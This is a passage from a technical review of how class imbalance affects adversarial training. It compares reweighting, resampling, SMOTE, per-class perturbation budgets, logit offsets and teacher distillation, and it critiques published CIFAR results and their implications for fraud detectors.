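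On SVHN, the weights had almost no effect, even though the rare classes were far less robust than average. This would be expected if the network could fit the perturbed digits, as in the one-field example, where class sizes still shift the boundary after the weights have lost their effect. It is also consistent with the separability explanation, since digits are probably easier to separate than animals and vehicles. But Wang and colleagues did not measure how well the networks fitted the perturbed training images, so other explanations remain possible.

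### Copying, discarding and inventing examples

*Oversampling* repeats positives, and *undersampling* discards negatives. A third method creates synthetic positives, most often with SMOTE, which places each new example at a random point on the line between a positive and another positive close to it. All three raise the proportion of positives in the training data, but none adds new observations of them.

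| Method | Information about positives | Information about negatives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Unchanged | Unchanged | Memorising the few positives |
| Oversampling | Unchanged | Unchanged | Memorising the few positives |
| Undersampling | Unchanged | Reduced | Missing uncommon kinds of negative |
| Synthetic positives | Adds an assumption about what lies between them | Unchanged | Training on examples that could not be real positives |
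| Collecting more positives | Increased | Unchanged | Collecting untypical positives |

Copying each positive ρ times gives the same total loss as weighting it by ρ. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why weights fail on separable data. The copies sit where the originals were, so the max-margin boundary does not move. The two methods can still differ in practice because networks train on small batches, and a single heavily weighted positive can dominate a batch. In adversarial training, the attack may also perturb each copy differently, but every perturbed copy stays within ε of the original.

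Undersampling does move the max-margin boundary. In the one-field example, keeping only 10 of the 990 negatives usually removes the ones farthest from their centre. The highest remaining negative then averages about −1.46, and the threshold moves from 0.85 to the midpoint. This agrees with Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing images from one class changed a network's predictions when weighting did not. They suggest undersampling as an alternative to weighting for deep networks with large training sets.

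When the model cannot fit all the training data, however, undersampling wastes data. In Stromberg and colleagues' model with 100 fields and 100 positives among 10,000 inputs, keeping only 100 negatives gives both classes a clean accuracy of 90.9% and a robust accuracy of 79.8%, compared with 95.3% and 88.0% for weighting. Undersampling leaves more noise in the estimated direction, which reduces the margin for both classes.

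Undersampling can lose more when the negatives are varied. Suppose 495 of the 99,000 honest applicants in the training data (0.5%) have an unusual but legitimate kind of income. After undersampling to 1,000 honest applicants, about five of them remain, and the detector may learn to treat such incomes as suspicious.

### What synthetic positives add

SMOTE creates new examples between existing positives, so they are useful only if the points there are also positive. In fraud data, a point between two real frauds may be an impossible record. For a linear detector that already separates the training data, SMOTE does not move the max-margin boundary, because a point between two positives is never closer to the boundary than the nearer of the two.

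*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, supports the view that SMOTE works mainly as a shift in the decision threshold. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons by G-mean, the geometric mean of the two classes' accuracies, which depends on the threshold. It won 49.7% of comparisons by ROC-AUC, which depends only on the ranking, and 34.3% by the area under the precision-recall curve. With strong learners, ROC-AUC did not differ between SMOTE and no resampling. However, the review cites one earlier benchmark in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of all four classifiers tested.

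These figures suggest that an operator who sets the threshold by a false-positive rate should not generally expect SMOTE to improve the ranking on clean inputs. The benchmark included no attacks, so the figures do not measure robustness or show whether SMOTE changes how far an attacker can lower the scores of positives.

### Memorisation and tests under attack

A flexible model can draw a small, separate region around each repeated positive. If adversarial training on the copies succeeds, each region extends at least ε from its positive in every direction. Robust recall on the training set can then reach 100% even though most new positives fall outside every region. Cho and colleagues warn that oversampling and heavy weights can cause overfitting on rare classes and harm the features a network learns.

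*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) reports such overfitting under attack, where robustness improves on training images but declines on new ones. It finds that data augmentation, which means training on altered copies such as shifted or cropped images, reduces this overfitting and substantially improves robustness. Unlike exact copying, augmentation uses the developer's outside knowledge, for example that a cropped horse is still a horse. Developers may find it harder to tell which changes to a fraudulent application leave it a realistic fraud.

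There is little direct evidence on resampling under attack, and Wang and colleagues left it to future work. In *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2023) found that during adversarial training on long-tailed CIFAR-10, the network classified most perturbed images as common classes, whereas on balanced data its predictions were spread evenly. They report that standard rebalancing methods only partly correct this bias, because there are too few rare images and too few perturbed images that the network misclassifies as rare classes.

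For fraud or malware detectors, a useful comparison would train separate detectors from the same positives, using weights, copied positives, fewer negatives or synthetic positives. It would set every detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on unaltered negatives. Any remaining difference in robust recall would then come from the scores rather than the choice of threshold.

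## Training methods that treat classes differently

Reweighting changes how much an error on each class counts. Adversarial training can also treat classes differently in how far the attack may move a training example (the perturbation budget), how far the correct class's score must exceed the other's (the margin), and which internal features the network learns. Changing the budget or the margin mostly moves the decision boundary, as reweighting does. Better features could in principle make both classes more robust.

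### Unequal budgets in the Gaussian example

Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023), in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, analyse adversarial training with a separate budget for each of two normal classes. Let ε₊ be the training budget for positives and ε₋ the budget for negatives. The training attack moves the positives' centre to ‖μ‖ − ε₊ and the negatives' centre to −‖μ‖ + ε₋, so the threshold with the lowest training risk is

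c = (ε₋ − ε₊)/2 + q / (2‖μ‖ − ε₊ − ε₋)

The first term is the midpoint between the shifted centres, and the second is the extra shift caused by imbalance. A larger budget for positives moves the midpoint towards the negatives, which helps the positives. It also brings the two centres closer together, which increases the extra shift and hurts the positives.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, when the imbalance is mild, training with a larger perturbation budget for the rare class lowers that class's clean and robust errors and raises those of the common class. In the Gaussian example, with a budget of 0.5 for negatives, their condition requires fewer than about 3.1 negatives per positive. At 99 negatives per positive, the larger budget has the opposite effect. The table shows the results when the attacker's actual budget is 0.5.

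| Training budget, positives | Training budget, negatives | Threshold | Robust recall | False-positive rate, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.53 | 48.7% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.59 | 46.5% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.80 | 38.3% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.06 | 66.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.65 | 80.3% | 0.40% |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | 0 | 93.3% | 2.3% |

A smaller budget for negatives always helps the positives. The budgets below zero in the last two rows represent what Zhou and colleagues call *anti-adversarial* perturbations, which move a training example in the direction that makes it easier to classify. The model is then trained on negatives that lie farther from the positives than the original ones do, so the threshold can move towards the negatives.

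In this example, an operator could have produced every row by changing the threshold, without retraining. Unequal budgets can do more than shift the threshold when some fields are fragile, because the budget then also affects which fields the detector uses.

### RobustLT

*Taming the Long Tail* builds a training method, RobustLT, on a similar analysis. It derives the budgets that would remove the effect of imbalance completely. In the notation of the Gaussian example, the threshold returns to 0 when

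ε₊ = ‖μ‖ − √((‖μ‖ − ε₋)² − 2q)

With two negatives per positive and a budget of 0.5 for negatives, the positives need a budget of about 1.07 to balance the classes. With 99 negatives per positive, the number under the square root is negative even when ε₋ is 0, so no pair of real-valued budgets balances the classes. In this example, balance is possible only up to about 7.4 negatives per positive.

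The analysis also sets a minimum for the common class's budget. The proof that training shifts weight from fragile fields to strong ones in its model requires each class's budget to exceed the fragile fields' average. A developer who cuts the negatives' budget below that level to help the positives may leave the detector relying on fields that an attacker can easily reverse.

For real networks, RobustLT replaces the exact solution with a simpler rule. The budget for class y is

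ε_y = (1 − α) · ε + α · ε · √(ln K_y) / M

Here K_y is the number of training examples in the most common class divided by the number in class y, and M is the average of √(ln K) over all training examples. The setting α controls how unequal the budgets are, and dividing by M keeps the average budget at ε. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, ε = 8/255 and α = 0.5, airplanes get a budget of 4/255, automobiles about 8/255 and trucks about 16/255.

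Each perturbation budget starts at zero and grows to its full size over the early part of training. This schedule lowers a bound on the final robust risk. The bound increases with how far the perturbed training data moves between steps, and small early perturbations limit that movement when the network is changing most.

With two classes and positives making up 1% of the data, the rule gives unworkable perturbation budgets. The negatives' budget is (1 − α)ε, so the positives' budget must be large enough to bring the average over the data back to ε. At α = 0.5, the positives' budget would be 50.5ε. Keeping it to 2ε would require an α of about 0.01, which leaves the negatives' budget almost unchanged at 0.99ε. A developer of a fraud detector would have to drop the fixed average and choose the two budgets directly.

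In the paper's own tests on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, RobustLT raised the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training from 58.3% to 61.6% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.2% to 27.5%. The gain under AutoAttack was larger when the base method already corrected for class sizes, from 34.6% to 37.5%. On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10, adding RobustLT to standard adversarial training raised accuracy on the 80 rarer classes under a 20-step attack from 13.3% to 16.3%.

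### Logit offsets and margins

A network gives each class a score, called a *logit*, before converting the scores to probabilities. *Balanced softmax*, the most common correction in long-tailed adversarial training, adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training data to that class's logit, but only during training. Because this offset already accounts for how rare positives are, the network does not have to learn it.

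In the Gaussian example, the log-odds of an input are 4x − q. If the loss includes the offset −q, the network learns the score 4x, and its threshold is 0. For two overlapping classes, the offset therefore gives the same detector as a weight of 99 on positives.

Like a weight, it fades when the model can fit every training example. If s is the network's score for "positive" over "negative", the loss late in training is about e^(q − s) for a positive and e^(s − q) for a negative. In the earlier one-field example, the threshold becomes

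c = 0.85 − q/L

As the steepness L grows from 5 to 500, the threshold moves from −0.07 to 0.84.

A *margin loss* penalizes the network when the correct class's logit doesn't lead a rival's by at least a margin m. The loss is max(0, m − lead), so it is zero once the lead reaches m. A developer can set a larger m for rare classes. But a larger lead doesn't necessarily mean the input is farther from the decision boundary, because a network can double every lead by doubling its logits without moving the boundary. Wu and colleagues' method, RoBal, limits this problem by basing each class's score only on the angle between the image's features and that class's weights. RoBal also uses a logit offset, and *Taming the Long Tail* attributes most of the method's gains to that offset, based on ablations.

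### Using the direction of errors

*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* takes RobustLT's budgets and balanced softmax as its starting point, and adds corrections based on the errors that the network makes under attack. Its training loss is the sum of three terms:

- balanced softmax loss on the clean images;
- a penalty for different predictions on the clean and perturbed versions of an image, with a weight and a strength that both depend on the class;
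- a margin loss on the perturbed images, applied only to selected pairs of classes.

Every ten passes through the data, the method attacks a subset of the training images and records each class's robust accuracy and where its errors go. Classes that do badly get a larger weight and a stronger penalty in the second term. For the third term, the method scores each pair of a true class i and a wrong class j as

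(share of attacked i that the network calls j) × √(size of j / size of the largest class) / (distance between their feature centres)

Suppose the network classifies 40% of attacked trucks as automobiles and 20% as airplanes, and the trucks' feature centre is 0.5 from the automobiles' and 1 from the airplanes'. At a ratio of 50, the pair scores are about 0.64 for automobiles and 0.20 for airplanes, so the loss pushes trucks away from automobiles about three times as hard as from airplanes. For each class, the loss uses only the three other classes with the highest scores.

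One weakness of the method is that it measures errors on training images. If the network has memorised the few images of a rare class, that class will look more robust than it is on new images, and the method will give it too little help.

A two-class detector can misclassify a positive only as a negative, so the method could enforce a margin selectively only if the developer divided the negatives into subtypes.

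### What the common classes lost

The same paper tests several methods with matching networks, data and attacks for a fair comparison. The table covers long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, a ResNet-18 network and a 20-step attack at 8/255. The paper gives averages over all ten classes and over the eight rarer ones. Because its test set is balanced, the average for the two most common classes, airplanes and automobiles, is five times the ten-class average minus four times the eight-class average.

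| Method | Clean accuracy, all | Robust accuracy, all | Robust accuracy, eight rarer | Robust accuracy, two most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.3% | 26.3% | 13.2% | 78.6% |
| With RobustLT | 56.7% | 30.9% | 18.6% | 80.0% |
| Balanced softmax | 70.0% | 32.0% | 22.8% | 68.9% |
| With confusion-geometry rebalancing | 71.8% | 35.3% | 27.9% | 64.8% |

Confusion-geometry rebalancing raised robust accuracy on the rarer classes by 14.7 points and lowered it on the common classes by 13.8. The overall average rose by 9 points because eight of the ten classes count as rare. With one rare class and one common class, the same changes would have raised the average by less than half a point.

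In all nine of the paper's combinations of network and base method on this dataset, robust accuracy fell by 7 to 29 points on the two common classes and rose by 6 to 21 points on the rarer ones. The rarer classes clearly gained more per class than the common ones lost in only two of the nine. The method therefore improves the ten-class average by trading robustness on the common classes for robustness on the rarer ones.

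RobustLT reduced the common classes' robust accuracy less. In the same nine combinations, it raised the rarer classes' robust accuracy by 2 to 10 points in all but one. The common classes gained slightly in two combinations, lost 3 points or less in five, and lost 9 and 11 points in the other two. The rarer classes did not gain with a PreActResNet trained with weight perturbation (which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images). There, both groups became slightly less robust and clean accuracy fell from 50.8% to 45.8%. This contradicts the consistent improvement that *Taming the Long Tail* reports, although these results come from a competitor's rerun, which may be less carefully tuned than the original.

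*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* tests the effect of its margin term in an ablation that uses TRADES as the base method. Adding the term to the rest of the method raised robust accuracy on the eight rarer classes from 24.6% to 27.1%, but cut it from about 79% to 66% on the two common classes, airplanes and automobiles. The overall average fell by half a point. The paper describes this as trading a small average gain for a substantial tail improvement, which leaves out the loss on the common classes.

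The trade-off looks similar under AutoAttack. Compared with standard adversarial training, the full method raised accuracy on the rarer classes from 15.5% to 25.1% and lowered it on the common ones from about 83% to 65%. The AutoAttack and 20-step results probably come from different training runs or checkpoints, because the paper lists the WideResNet baseline at 26.9% under the 20-step attack but 28.9% under AutoAttack, which is normally the harder test.

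The label "rare" is also loose here, because the eight rarer classes include birds, with about 2,100 training images, as well as trucks, with 100. An average over all eight does not show how well the method protects trucks.

### Separating the classes and learning from a balanced teacher

Both classes could become more robust if a network learned features that separate them better, just as both become more robust in the Gaussian example when their centres are farther apart.

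In 2021, Wang and colleagues proposed *separable reweighted adversarial training* to address the sharp trade-off between cats and horses. The method adds a term to the reweighted loss that pulls together the features of perturbed images from the same class and pushes different classes apart. However, separating the features does not necessarily increase the margin in input space. If the features lie twice as far apart but the same change to an image also moves them twice as far, the margin stays the same.

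Cho and colleagues instead use a second network as a teacher. Their method has three steps:

1. Build a balanced dataset by repeating images of rare classes and discarding images of common ones. At a ratio of 50, each CIFAR-10 class gets 2,500 images, so each truck appears 25 times and half of the airplanes go.
2. Train the teacher on this dataset with standard adversarial training.
3. Train the final network on the original data. Its loss is balanced softmax on the perturbed images plus α times a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher, which sees the clean version of each image.

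The teacher does not need high overall accuracy. Of the four teachers that Cho and colleagues tried on long-tailed CIFAR-100, the balanced one had the lowest overall accuracy but produced the best final network. The balanced teacher contributes predictions that are less biased towards the common classes.

The next table gives their results on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, a ResNet-18 and a 20-step attack at 8/255. The first four columns use the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, and the last uses the model at the end of training. The figures for the other nine classes are calculated from the overall average and the accuracy on trucks.

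| Method | Clean, all | Robust, all | Robust, trucks | Robust, other nine | Robust, trucks at end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.7% | 29.3% | 1.0% | 32.4% | 2.2% |
| RoBal | 70.5% | 35.3% | 33.1% | 35.6% | 15.9% |
| Balanced softmax (AT-BSL) | 68.4% | 35.9% | 22.0% | 37.4% | 8.7% |
| Self-distillation | 70.8% | 38.9% | 36.9% | 39.1% | 36.2% |

The self-distillation results are better evidence against a strict trade-off between classes. Compared with balanced softmax, self-distillation raised robustness by 15 points for trucks and by almost 2 points on average for the other nine classes, though airplanes could still have become less robust. Cho and colleagues also plot robustness for ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes. Their method was the most robust in every group except the one with the most common classes, where RoBal did better.

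The abstract reports a 20.3-point improvement in rare-class robustness on CIFAR-10, measured at the end of training, after the older methods had overfitted. At each method's best checkpoint, the lead over RoBal is 3.8 points, and with the usual 1,000 test images of trucks, sampling error alone is about 4 points either way. Self-distillation seems to help partly by preventing late overfitting, but it did not do so in a larger network, a WideResNet, where robust accuracy on trucks fell from 33.7% at the best checkpoint to 12.7% at the end.

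Self-distillation's advantage over balanced softmax also shrinks when the rare classes have very few images, because a teacher trained on repeated copies of them learns little that it can transfer to the student. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10, robust accuracy on the ten rarest classes was 17.9% with self-distillation and 12.4% with balanced softmax. With a ratio of 50, when those classes have only 10 to 14 images each, the figures were 5.2% and 4.2%.

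### Constraining the training attack

*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* starts from a different diagnosis. With few real examples of a class to guide it, adversarial training may spend its effort on perturbed images whose features resemble no real member of that class. The method therefore changes what the training attack looks for. It maximises

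classification loss − λ · (distance from the class's typical features)

so that the attack prefers perturbed images that the network misclassifies but whose features still resemble the true class. The size of the budget stays the same.

To measure the distance, the method first trains a small generator network for each class to produce typical features from random numbers. As printed, however, the generator's training loss compares each output with a randomly chosen real example. Whatever the random input, the output that minimises this loss is the class average. The penalty would then measure distance from that average rather than from the varied features of real examples. If the frauds are of several distinct types, the average might resemble none of them.

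A second term pushes the classifier's weight vectors towards equal lengths and equal angles between them, because training on imbalanced data can squeeze the rare classes' vectors together. With two classes, equal angles mean opposite directions. But any straight boundary between two classes in feature space can already be written with opposite weight vectors, so this term would do little for a fraud detector beyond limiting the length of its weights.

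The theory offers limited support. One theorem states that wide enough angles keep the prediction constant within the budget around every input, but this cannot hold for any detector that uses both labels, because some possible inputs lie right at its boundary. A second theorem bounds the robust risk by the training objective, but its proof adds the distance penalty where the objective subtracts it. A corollary that divides an input's lead in logits by twice the steepness of the features is a sound version of the margin formula from the opening section.

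The paper's main results are for long-tailed CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 100 and a ResNet-18:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, overall | AutoAttack, class-balanced | AutoAttack, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.1% | 25.9% | 17.3% | 12.1% |
| Self-distillation | 60.1% | 31.5% | 23.1% | 16.1% |
| Manifold-constrained training | 62.3% | 34.6% | 27.4% | 20.0% |

The new method leads in every column, but the figures may not be accurate to within a few points. For the same dataset and ratio, its overall accuracy under AutoAttack is 31.5% in one of the paper's other tables and as high as 37.6% in another. That 6.1-point difference is larger than the method's 3-point lead over self-distillation. The paper's test set was probably imbalanced too, because the overall and class-balanced columns differ and they would be equal on a balanced test set.

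For that reason, these results are not comparable with those of Cho and colleagues, who report 18.7% for self-distillation under AutoAttack at the much milder ratio of 10. Surprisingly, each of the two additions in the ablation raised clean accuracy by less than half a point on its own, but together they raised it by 6 points. The paper states that a moderate alignment term does not harm the common classes and supports this with a plot, but its tables give no separate results for those classes.

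### The same trade at 1% prevalence

An average over ten classes makes a trade look cheap when most of the classes gain from it. Suppose a fraud detector at 1% prevalence changed by as much as the ResNet did with confusion-geometry rebalancing. Among 1,000 frauds, it would catch 147 more under attack. Where attackers alter only frauds, the cost is the accuracy lost on clean honest inputs. Clean accuracy on the two common classes fell from 96.6% to 86.4%, which would mean about 10,000 more false alarms among 99,000 honest applicants. (The paper's text gives a different clean accuracy for the rarer classes than its table does. With the text's figure, the cost would be about 2,100 false alarms.)

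This comparison illustrates scale and is not a forecast. Some of the errors on automobiles are images that the network classified as trucks, which a detector would not count as errors if it treated both classes as negatives. The figures also come from networks that choose the class with the highest score. A bank that tolerates a 5% false-positive rate would raise the threshold to stay within that limit, and would lose some of the added recall. How much would remain is unknown, because these image experiments measure accuracy by class without holding the false-positive rate fixed.
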